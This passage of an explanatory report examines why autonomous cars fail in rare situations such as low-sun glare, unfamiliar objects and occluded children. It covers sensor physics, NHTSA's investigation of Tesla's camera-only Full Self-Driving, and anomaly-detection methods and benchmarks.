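# Edge-case perception failures in autonomous driving, and whether hand-written rules can cover them

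## How a self-driving car sees, and what an edge case is

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake for part or all of a trip. The software has to work out from sensor readings where the road runs, what else is on it and how those things are moving, a task engineers call perception. Perception has become good on ordinary streets in ordinary light. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported more than 200 million miles driven without a human driver. Unusual situations are still hard, such as a low sun shining straight into the camera, a strange object in the lane or a child running after a ball.

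An edge case is a driving situation too rare or unusual for the developers to have planned or trained for specifically. A situation stops being an edge case for a team once that team has written a rule for it or gathered enough examples to train on. The long tail is the large set of situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of driving risk. If a thousand kinds of situation each occur once every 10 million miles, a car meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average, and a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week meets 200 a week.

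Emergency scenes are a current example. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, warned developers about driverless cars that drove into active emergency scenes or did not respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A large fleet routinely comes across fire crews working in the road, though most drivers seldom do.

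Some people argue that engineers can never write enough rules to cover the long tail of rare situations, and that systems that learn from data handle unfamiliar situations better. Others reply that learned systems also fail on rare cases, and less predictably. Judging between these views requires a basic understanding of how a self-driving car works.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that reaches it, so it is the only one of the usual sensors that can read a road sign or tell a red light from a green one. It doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer that from the image. It also depends on light from other sources.

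Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that takes 200 nanoseconds to go there and back has hit something 30 metres away. Many thousands of these measurements give a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works by day or night, but it can't detect the colour of a traffic light. Radar works in a similar way with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly from the change in frequency of the returning wave. It also works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera.

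Waymo combines all three and argues that no single sensor can replace the combination. It also gives the car a detailed street map, which helps when visibility is poor. Tesla relies on cameras. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes its planned Cybercab as having eight cameras and no lidar or radar. Carmakers choose cameras alone largely because they are cheaper. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) puts the hardware cost of a Waymo vehicle at roughly ten times that of a comparable Tesla. Using several kinds of sensor helps because they tend to fail under different conditions. When the sun blinds a camera, a car with lidar can still measure distance, while a camera-only car has to rely on its other cameras.

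### One pedestrian, from sensor to brakes

A car is moving at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second, when a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. In a modular system, which splits driving into separate stages, four stages process data about her before the car brakes.

Detection software first searches the camera image and the lidar points for objects. For the pedestrian, it produces a box with a position, a size, a label ("pedestrian") and a confidence score, and it produces a new box with each new set of sensor readings. Tracking links these boxes over time as one object and computes from the change in position that she is walking towards the lane at 1.4 metres a second. Prediction then estimates where she will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths, such as crossing, stopping or turning back, each with a probability. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car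 that keep it clear of her likely paths. Finally, a control stage turns the plan into steering and braking commands.

If the four stages take half a second, the car covers 7 metres before it brakes. Firm braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 16 metres, so the car stops with 17 metres to spare. If detection misses her for one more second, the margin falls to 3 metres. An error in one stage also affects the stages after it. If detection labels her as a post, prediction will forecast that she stays where she is, and the planner will keep driving even though it is working correctly.

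### Separate stages or one network

The weakness of this design is in how the stages connect. Engineers may tune detection to score well on a detection benchmark, although that score is only loosely related to good driving, and prediction may produce forecasts that the planner can't use. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats this problem as the reason end-to-end systems emerged. Developers train an end-to-end system as a single network, from sensor input to planned path. They use the error in the planned path to adjust every part of the network, including the parts nearest the camera.

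*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names two main ways of training such a network. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy what human drivers did. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, typically in simulation, and learns from a score for each outcome. Tesla moved to this kind of design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, one neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code in that version.

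The contrast between the two designs is weaker than the marketing suggests. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how a team trains a network, and that a network with distinct modules can be trained the same way. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports the remark and concludes that Waymo's system is end-to-end in this sense. It also speculates that Tesla and the British start-up Wayve play down how modular their systems are because investors like the simpler story. Wayve's published architecture diagram does, however, include a separate "safety expert sub-system".

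A team has to test whichever design it chooses, and the cheap way is to replay a recording and compare the system's choices with what the human driver did. In a recording, however, the woman at the kerb walks on whether or not the software brakes. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video in which the traffic doesn't react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it meets next, so if the car brakes, the woman sees it slow down and hurries or waits.

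### Who takes over, and who investigates

What happens after a failure depends on who is responsible for the driving. US regulators use the engineering body SAE's scale of driving automation, which NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it can control both, but the human must stay fully engaged. At Level 3 the system drives itself in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human on standby while it stays within its operating limits, and a Level 5 system has no such limits.

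Two of these matter most here. Driver assistance is automation that a human must supervise at all times. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is in this category, at Level 2, however much of the trip it handles. A driverless system, such as Waymo's robotaxis, operates at Level 4, with no one in the car responsible for driving. The levels describe who is responsible, not how well the system drives, but that responsibility determines what each system can do in an edge case. A driver-assistance system can hand over a scene it can't interpret to the person behind the wheel, provided that person is paying attention. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* covers a letter to the government that cited 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. A driverless system must have its own fallback, such as slowing down and stopping somewhere safe.

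A Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and light in which its developers intend it to operate. A company can keep its cars out of snow by declaring snow outside the domain, but it can't do the same for a mattress that falls off a truck.

Two US agencies investigate failures. NHTSA can demand information from manufacturers, investigate suspected defects and oversee recalls. Its authority covers driving software because the law treats automated driving systems as vehicle equipment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes, determines a probable cause and issues recommendations, but it cannot order a recall.

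Much of the public crash record comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, whose current version took effect in June 2025. It requires the companies it names to report a crash on a public road if the automation was on during the crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. They must report within five days if the crash involved a death, a hospital transport, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For systems at Level 3 and above, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. Less serious crashes involving those systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

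These reports are a weak basis for comparing systems. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the reporting order as an early-warning mechanism, keeps it in its current form, and mentions a plan to turn it into regulation. The reports don't include fleet mileage, so they can't be used alone to calculate crash rates. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year from systems at Level 3 and above and about 3,700 from Level 2 systems. The reporting requirements are broader for systems at Level 3 and above, so the difference isn't evidence that they crash more. NHTSA also says on its crash data page that companies sometimes labeled driver assistance systems as automated driving systems in older reports, and vice versa.

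Two other gaps are worse for the study of edge cases. Near-misses go unreported, so there is no record when a car misreads an object but avoids a crash by luck. Companies may also ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. An outsider would need these items most to tell an edge case from an ordinary mistake.

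### Three points of failure

People often say that a self-driving car "didn't see" something. The phrase covers three different faults, and they call for different repairs.

Glare from a low sun is a sensor problem. When direct sunlight overwhelms part of a camera image, the pixels there carry no information about what lies in that direction, and software cannot recover it. Software can still detect the loss and warn the driver or slow the car. A federal investigation is examining whether Tesla's system does so in time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* describes the investigation as concerning reduced visibility on the road.

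A self-driving car can misinterpret a strange object in its lane even when its sensors detect it clearly, and a better camera would not fix that error. For example, the camera may capture a sharp image of a sofa and the lidar may return its outline, but the system discards the sofa because it resembles nothing in the training data, or labels it as something harmless.

A child running into the road after a ball is a planning problem, and it is the case people most often mistake for a perception failure. A parked van hides the child from both cameras and lidar, so the system may correctly detect everything visible, including the ball, and still make the mistake of keeping its speed. A careful driver slows down because someone might follow the ball. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child in Santa Monica, and much of the argument about that collision concerns the car's speed before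 the child came into view.

Some failures are hard to classify as errors of perception or of decision. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead while the lanes beside it are clear. A system could measure every distance correctly and still drive past the flames, which could be called a misreading or a bad decision. NHTSA's complaint about cars that fail to "recognize and respond to" flares also combines the two, and they are hard to tell apart from outside the car. Whether engineers can tell them apart from the system's internal data depends on its design. Waymo's engineers can check the list of objects that their perception module produced. A network that outputs only steering commands provides no such list, unless its developers also train it to report what it detects, as some do.

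### What the argument is about

Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that hand-coding a rule for every edge case is impractical because the space of driving situations is "effectively unbounded". Ten features of a scene with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, and a real street has far more than ten features that matter. A stronger argument is that nobody can even list all the features. "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer," Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, adds that rules are also hard to write for ordinary driving, because they have to express human preferences. For instance, how early to brake for an obstacle depends on speed, comfort and the patience of whoever is behind.

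This is a convincing argument against writing a rule for each situation, but a rule doesn't have to name its situation. "Do not drive into anything solid" covers the sofa, the mattress and objects nobody has thought of yet, and "slow down where parked vehicles hide the kerb" covers the child without mentioning a ball. The weakness of these general rules is that they work only if the car's perception system detects that something solid is there, or that something hides the kerb.

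The unbounded space of possible situations is a problem for learning too, because training data is finite. Nebot and Berrio Perez concede that a network trained by imitation can struggle with rare cases, because examples are sparse or absent and human drivers react inconsistently. Their remedy is a second phase of training on edge cases that the fleet has collected or a simulator has generated. This may work well, but it still partly handles the long tail case by case, in the hope that the network generalises from the cases it gets. We need evidence to know how far it generalises, and can't work that out by counting possible situations.

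Detection in modern self-driving systems, including modular ones, is already learned. The debate also tends to assume a car that hardly anyone builds now, in which hand-written code defines what a pedestrian looks like. Even Nebot and Berrio Perez, whose subtitle contrasts "rule-based driving" with large learned models, note that the stages of the older design may use machine learning. At Waymo, one learned component fuses the sensor data and outputs objects, and another predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A separate layer, which Waymo also describes as AI-based, then checks the path and enforces hard physical limits and traffic laws.

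Hand-written rules are still used mainly in planning, in monitoring (such as checking that the camera is delivering a usable image) and in the fallback when something has gone wrong. Engineers therefore have to decide which parts of the system to code by hand, and the answer may differ for the sun, the sofa and the child.

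## Seeing into a low sun, and noticing when the camera cannot

Failure in low sun is the easiest of the three to explain because the problem starts in the camera, before any software interprets the image. It is much harder to build a car that notices the problem in time, which is the subject of a US federal investigation covering about 3.2 million Teslas.

### How a low sun hides a pedestrian

Each pixel in a camera sensor gathers electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it during the exposure, up to a limit. Once a pixel is full, or saturated, it outputs its maximum value, whether the light was just enough to fill it or a thousand times more.

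The sun's disc is about half a degree wide, so it saturates only a small patch of the image, roughly a dozen pixels across on a camera that spreads 1,936 pixels over an 85-degree view. At 40 metres, that patch hides a strip about 35 centimetres wide, enough to cover part of a pedestrian. Low sun is more than a nuisance because it also degrades the image outside this patch.

An ordinary camera has to use one exposure for the whole scene. With the sun in view, it shortens the exposure so that the sky doesn't wash out, which makes everything in shade darker. A pedestrian standing against the sun has her shaded side towards the camera. A longer exposure would show her better but saturate more of the sky and road around her.

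Engineers describe the difficulty using dynamic range, the ratio between the highest and lowest luminance a camera can record in one picture. Luminance (L) is the brightness of a surface viewed from the camera, in candelas per square metre. In decibels, dynamic range is 20 log10(Lmax/Lmin), so each tenfold increase in the ratio adds 20 decibels.

A low sun is roughly 1.5 million times as bright as the pedestrian's grey coat, a ratio of about 124 decibels (20 log10 of 1,500,000). This estimate assumes round figures. With the sun a few degrees above the horizon, a surface facing it receives 10,000 lux. The sun's disc covers about 0.000068 steradians of sky, so its luminance is 10,000 divided by 0.000068, or about 150 million candelas per square metre. The coat receives 1,000 lux from the sky and reflects 30% of it. The luminance of a matt surface is the reflected light divided by π, which gives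 about 100 candelas per square metre for the coat. Haze or a darker coat could change the ratio by ten decibels or more.

A sensor that records 4,096 brightness levels in one exposure covers 72 decibels. If the exposure were short enough to keep the sun's disc below saturation, the coat would register at less than a three-hundredth of one level and appear black. In practice, a camera lets the disc saturate and uses its range on the rest of the scene. High-dynamic-range sensors cover a wider range by combining long and short exposures, or pixels of different sensitivity, and makers of automotive sensors advertise 120 decibels or more. Even these may fail to capture the full range of many scenes, according to *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani, 2024).

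Even a sensor with unlimited dynamic range would have trouble with a low sun, because some of the sun's light lands on the wrong pixels. Ideally, a point of light in focus would reach a single pixel, but Alam and colleagues explain that in a real camera some of the light scatters and reflects inside the lens and camera body and reaches other pixels. Cameras on self-driving cars are especially prone to this because manufacturers tend to use simple lenses without anti-glare coatings to save money and space. Dirt and scratches on a windscreen in front of the camera scatter more light.

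The scattered light acts like a veil over the image. Say the veil near the sun has a hundred-thousandth of the disc's luminance, or 1,500 candelas per square metre. Without it, the coat has a luminance of 100 and the wall behind it 300, so the wall is three times as bright. The veil raises these to 1,600 and 1,800, which makes the wall only an eighth brighter. The raw reading still contains the difference of 200, but an ordinary picture with 256 brightness levels covering luminances up to 20,000 would give it only two or three levels.

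Saturation therefore destroys information that the veil only obscures. Better software can recover a pedestrian hidden by the veil, but when the image is saturated, the car needs another sensor or a way to detect that its camera can't see.

### What software can get back

Glare-reduction software tries to remove the veil before the detector sees the image. Alam and colleagues treat the recorded image as the true scene smeared by a glare spread function, which describes how much light from a point lands at a distance of r pixels from where it belongs:

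g(r) = p₁ δ(r) + p₂ exp(−p₃ r^p₄)

The first term is the light that lands correctly (δ is zero everywhere except at r = 0). The second is the veil, which fades with distance at a rate set by the fitted numbers p₃ and p₄. To fit the function, the researchers photographed a bright 2-millimetre hole in cardboard at several exposures and with several cameras and lenses. The function has to extend to twice the size of the image because a bright pixel in one corner can affect the opposite corner.

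With g known, the software can reverse the smearing with a calculation called deconvolution. This fails if the sun has saturated its pixels, because the software needs the sun's true brightness to work out how much veil to subtract, and a saturated pixel doesn't record it. The method therefore estimates the brightness of the saturated region first, using a technique borrowed from software that removes haze from photographs, so the correction depends on an educated guess. It may remove the veil from a pedestrian standing near the sun, but it can't restore a pedestrian whose own pixels are saturated.

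The researchers tested their method and several rivals on object detection, object recognition, tracking, depth estimation and lane detection, using a tunnel scene and recordings from a real autonomous vehicle. They report better performance across these tasks and at varying levels of glare. For each task, they treated the same algorithm's output on the same scene under even lighting as the correct answer. This measures how much of the glare's effect the software undoes, but if the algorithm misses a pedestrian under even lighting, missing her in glare counts as correct.

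Another approach trains the detector on glare instead of altering the image. Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) built a dataset for this in *GLARE*, using dashboard-camera footage shot around Orlando, Florida. From about 40 hours of video, they kept the 18 minutes and 11 seconds that showed a traffic sign and sun glare together, and drew 2,157 labelled images from it, covering 41 classes of sign. They then trained several kinds of detector in three different ways and tested them on the glare images. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds each sign, names it correctly and draws a tight box around it.

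| Training images | Average score on signs in glare |
|---|---|
| An existing US sign dataset without glare | 19.4 |
| Signs in glare | 39.6 |
| A mixture of both | 42.3 |

The score doubled with no change to the camera, so the images still held enough information to find the signs, and much of the original loss came from a gap in the training data. This is a point in favour of learned components, because nobody had to write down what a sign looks like through glare.

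The true gain is probably smaller than the one in the table. All the glare images came from the same few cameras in the same area, so a detector trained on some of them also learned what Orlando looks like through those cameras, which it couldn't have learned from the older dataset. The glare images also leave out the worst cases, where glare hid the sign completely, because a person had to find each sign to draw a box around it.

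The scores from both studies are too old to show how well a 2026 car copes with low sun. Today's detectors are different networks, and a company with a large fleet can collect more low-sun footage in a day than the two studies had in total. The limit that neither method can overcome still applies, however, because it comes from the information in the pixels.

### Sensors that don't need the sun to behave

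Radar avoids this problem almost completely because sunlight is negligible at the frequencies it uses. It measures the distance and speed of a car ahead as well at sunset as at noon. However, ordinary car radar has trouble distinguishing a stopped vehicle from a bridge or sign above the road.

Lidar is less immune, although it works well by day. Its receiver detects reflected laser light in the near infrared, and sunlight contains plenty of that. A narrow filter blocks most of the other wavelengths, and the receiver records only during the short time in which an echo could return, but some sunlight still gets through as background noise. Because the laser echo weakens with distance and this noise doesn't, strong sun shortens lidar's range, and dark, distant objects are the first to go undetected. A receiver pointing straight at the sun may return nothing useful from that direction. The rest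 of its view usually remains usable, and lidar has no single exposure setting that darkens the whole scene.

Having a second sensor doesn't guarantee that a car will react. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S with both a camera and a radar drove under the side of a trailer that was crossing the highway, and the car's driver died. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver-assistance system. In 2017, the NTSB found that the truck driver had failed to yield and that the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation, which Tesla's design allowed him to do for long periods. It also found that the system wasn't designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and didn't identify this one. The NTSB didn't attribute the crash to glare, though many people still do. Tesla had said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white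 trailer against a brightly lit sky.

Tesla removed the forward radar from new cars in May 2021 and began removing the short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, reportedly overruled engineers who warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras. Electrek is openly hostile to the decision, but it also published Musk's explanation from private messages to its editor. Musk agreed that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than signal. Electrek responds that high-resolution radars did exist.

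Musk's argument is worth taking seriously for ordinary driving. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera shows an overhead sign, the software has to choose between them, and the wrong choice makes the car brake hard on an empty motorway. The argument is weakest in glare, when the camera provides little information and even a coarse radar echo is very useful. Software could in principle rely more on the radar whenever the camera is blinded, but it would have to detect the blinding first, as would the software in a camera-only car.

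### The federal investigation of Tesla

When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it developed a degradation detection system, which notices lost visibility and warns the driver, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Low sun was never strictly an edge case for Tesla, because the company had planned for poor visibility. A driver who commutes west in the evening faces it every clear day, and NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common".

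NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) on 17 October 2024 to find out whether Full Self-Driving (FSD) detected reduced visibility and responded to it properly. Four crashes prompted the evaluation. In one, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The other three involved Model 3s, and the report of one of these crashes alleged an injury.

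On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is usually its last step before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The upgrade expanded the investigation from about 2.4 million cars to 3,203,754 by adding newer model years. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and adds six more recent incidents for analysis.

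NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it.

An alert just before impact is almost useless. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second. If the driver needs two and a half seconds to look up, understand and brake, the car travels 69 metres before it starts to slow, and another 64 metres under firm braking. That driver needs a warning almost five seconds ahead to stop short of a stationary vehicle. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system could not handle the conditions, or that they needed to step in.

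Tesla has since changed the detector. It began work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it sent NHTSA its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, and that it would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA doubts the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

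These nine crashes don't show how often the detector fails. Investigators selected the events because they ended in crashes, so cases where the detector worked would not be included. Calculating a crash rate for the 3.2 million cars would require knowing how far they drove on FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not broken down by visibility. The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

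Tesla's most ambitious claim is that it has solved the problem at the camera. On an earnings call in April 2025 it described a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting", which NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation reports as a claim to eliminate degradation from glare. Very little about it is public. If the phrase means that the network receives raw sensor readings instead of a processed picture, the idea is sound, because the difference of 200 between coat and wall survives in the raw reading and nearly vanishes in the picture. But a full pixel is full in the raw reading too, so this would not eliminate the degradation, at least with a sensor of the usual kind. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, a list of the hardware and software versions that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

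Those questions are part of a list of 24 that the agency sent on 2 July 2026. In the same list, it asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the title that the document shows radar detecting what cameras miss, which is plausible, but the document hasn't been published. The agency also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. One is that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD can operate in all conditions, in reply to a post with a video that described it as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

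Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the crash data and the tests of photon-counting. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, treats the investigation as still under way. No recall or closure appears to have been reported by early December.

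Outsiders may not learn much even after Tesla has answered everything. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier reply, so no public version exists. In December 2025, Tesla also requested confidentiality for data on 22 reported incidents, and in March 2026 it did the same for data on eight more.

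### A rule that needs to know when the car is blind

"If blinded, slow down" is about as easy as a hand-written rule gets. The difficult part is getting the system to recognize when its camera is blinded.

Tesla's detection of poor visibility seems to be learned, judging by NHTSA's questions about two versions of it, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, NHTSA asks for the size of the training set, the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust, and the threshold at which the system decides that visibility is too poor. If it is learned, the rule depends on a network that, like any other, can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

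Choosing the threshold is hard even for a good detector, because blindness is rare. Suppose the software checks the camera once a second, and the camera goes blind for ten seconds once in every 100 hours of driving. Of the 360,000 checks in that time, ten fall in blind seconds. A detector that catches 99% of blind seconds and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 clear seconds will produce about ten true alarms and 36 false ones. A car that braked at every alarm would brake needlessly about once every three hours, possibly with a lorry close behind. Raising the threshold can remove most false alarms, but the detector will then usually miss more of the blind seconds.

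NHTSA is looking for signs of this trade-off. It asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking related to poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Too many false alarms would be one reason to soften an alert, but a driver who has stopped watching the road is less likely to notice a silent yellow message.

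Engineers could hand-write parts of the detector. A short calculation using the time and the car's position and heading can predict that the sun will be in front of the camera after the next bend. Another simple check counts the saturated pixels in the part of the image that shows the car's path. Neither check needs training data, and anyone can inspect them. However, the sun calculation won't catch dust, fog or a reflection from a wet road, and the pixel count won't catch a veil of scattered light that doesn't saturate any pixels.

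Another simple rule addresses what went wrong in several of these crashes. If a tracked vehicle disappears from the camera's view without leaving the lane, the software can assume it is still there and slow down. This only helps if FSD detected the vehicle in the first place. If it didn't, safety depends on how often the car fails to detect that its cameras can't see, at the threshold its makers chose, and how many seconds of warning it gives the driver. NHTSA has asked Tesla for those figures, which also matter for judging any other camera-only car.

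## Detecting objects the system was never taught

A sofa in the lane is a novel object, meaning that its kind is absent or nearly absent from the training data. Most detection software assigns each object to one of a fixed set of classes, and the sofa doesn't belong to any of them.

### Why a sofa becomes a car, or nothing

Most detectors use closed-set classification. Developers fix a list of classes before training, and the network can only choose from that list. Take a detector with four classes: car, pedestrian, cyclist and background, which stands for everything the car can ignore. For each region of the image, the network computes a raw score for each class. A function called softmax then turns these scores into shares that add up to 100%:

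share of a class = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Here are invented scores for the same sofa from two angles.

| Class | Side view: score | Side view: share | End view: score | End view: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2.1 | 36% | 3.7 | 74% |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 6% | 0.3 | 2% |
| Cyclist | 0.0 | 4% | 0.0 | 2% |
| Background | 2.5 | 54% | 2.5 | 22% |

When the sofa is viewed from the side, the detector classifies it as background and leaves it off the list of objects. When it is viewed from the end, the detector reports a car with 74% confidence. That mistake is often harmless, because the planner brakes for a car too. It becomes dangerous when the label leads the system to predict the wrong movement, for instance that the sofa will drive off when the light turns green.

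The 74% is weaker evidence than it seems, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If every score in the end view were 5 points lower, there would be far less evidence for each class, but the shares would be the same. Some detectors avoid this by scoring each class separately, so all the scores can be low. The sofa then usually falls below the detection threshold, and the car misses it. Developers can also add a class called "other", but they have to train it on particular examples, and the next object may resemble none of them.

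### Checking whether the space is full

The most direct remedy is to detect which parts of the space around the car are occupied, without identifying the objects in them. Software divides that space into small cells and marks each one as free, occupied or unknown. With lidar, a return from above the road surface marks a cell as occupied, and the cells the pulse crossed on the way are marked as free. A sofa 30 metres ahead produces plenty of returns, so the system can detect it without having been trained on furniture. Engineers can write a basic version of this by hand, although separating the road from things lying on it gets harder on hills and broken surfaces.

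A car without lidar needs a learned occupancy grid, in which a network estimates from camera images which cells are full. This should generalise better than a list of classes, since the network can learn about solid shapes from every object in its training data, named or not. However, it can still mark a full cell as empty if the object's surface or surroundings are unfamiliar.

Small and thin objects are the hardest to detect. If a lidar scans in rows 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between rows is 22 centimetres at 64 metres, about the distance a car needs to brake firmly to a stop from 100 km/h. At that distance, a plank 15 centimetres high gets at most one row of points, and a chain across a driveway gets even fewer points.

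False alarms come from harmless things that occupy space. Exhaust on a cold morning, spray from a lorry, tall grass and a drifting plastic bag can all reflect laser light, and a car that braked for every occupied cell would brake for all of them. Engineers can filter out faint or short-lived returns, but the same filter may remove a real hazard such as a chain. They can also have the system estimate how much harm a collision would do, which helps with the plastic bag, but the system could then misjudge the danger of hitting something solid.

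### Scoring how unfamiliar something looks

An anomaly score measures how poorly part of a scene fits the known classes. The simplest score is 1 minus the largest share the classifier gives any known class, and *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) uses it as a first step. The sofa scores 0.46 from the side and 0.26 from the end. An ordinary car with a 98% share scores 0.02, and a half-hidden pedestrian with a 60% share scores 0.40. A threshold of 0.3 flags the pedestrian as an unknown object and misses the sofa seen from the end. Lowering it to 0.2 catches the sofa from both angles but also flags everything the classifier is less than 80% sure of.

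Newer methods measure unfamiliarity more directly. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas et al., 2026) uses existing large networks, trained on unlabelled images, to turn each patch of a street scene into a list of numbers. It then fits a probability model to the patches in Cityscapes, a dataset of ordinary street scenes with 19 classes. A patch that is improbable under every class gets a high anomaly score. The method needs no examples of anomalies, which makes it attractive for detecting rare events.

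However, a system can't judge danger by unfamiliarity alone. A traffic cone is ordinary at the roadside but a hazard in the lane, and a method that looks only for strange textures won't flag it in either place. Mu and colleagues tried to correct this by taking objects from Cityscapes scenes and placing them on the road, creating over 6,000 training images in which only the object's position was wrong. Their system still flagged a carriage and some distant mountains as anomalies. A car wouldn't brake for the mountains, because they aren't in its path. The harmful false alarms come from things on the road itself, such as the drawing on the tarmac that Delić and colleagues use as an example.

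### Searching by name

Vision-language models learn from pictures with captions, so they can compare part of an image with a phrase. An open-vocabulary detector uses this to search an image for whatever someone types in. Given the phrase "a sofa on the road", it may find one even though no driving dataset includes sofas. Unlike an occupancy grid, it also names the object, which could help the planner tell a paper bag from a concrete block.

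Delić and colleagues criticize VL4AD, a vision-language method, for depending on a hand-written dictionary of concepts. The dictionary is more powerful than a list of classes because one word covers sofas of every shape, but someone still has to choose the entries. A longer dictionary also gives the model more chances to match a shadow or a patch of repaired road to an entry by mistake. Mu and colleagues add that vision-language models are poor at judging whether an object belongs where it is.

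Delić and colleagues take the opposite approach and name what is ordinary. They use SAM 3, Meta's model for outlining whatever a phrase describes, to find road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, then set the anomaly score in those areas to the lowest value in the image. This removes many false alarms, but if SAM 3 outlines a grey plank as part of the road, the plank gets the lowest score too.

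Speed is a more practical obstacle. The full method takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres. The SAM 3 step takes up three-quarters of that time. The method is too slow for braking, but it could be useful for searching recordings for rare objects to train on. Mu and colleagues' smaller network takes 0.07 seconds on a powerful desktop card, during which the same car travels about one metre.

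### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers compare these methods on public collections of images with unusual objects. Lost and Found (2016) has about 2,100 labelled images of small objects, such as crates and toys, that researchers placed on roads. Fishyscapes (2019) relabels part of that collection and adds a "Static" set, made by pasting foreign objects into ordinary street scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) uses real photographs and keeps their labels secret. One track has larger anomalies anywhere in the scene, and the other has small obstacles on the road.

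CODA (2022) is closer to what a fleet meets. It has 1,500 real driving scenes with about four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. Its creators found that ordinary detectors, which they had trained on large driving datasets, reached an average recall of at most 12.8%. (This is the share of objects found, averaged over how tightly the box has to fit.)

The other benchmarks mostly score pixels, using average precision (AP) and the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an anomaly, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the method flags. AP is the average of precision over all levels of recall as the threshold for flagging a pixel falls, so 100% means that every anomalous pixel scored higher than every normal one. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the method flags when the threshold is set so that it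 flags 95% of the anomalous ones.

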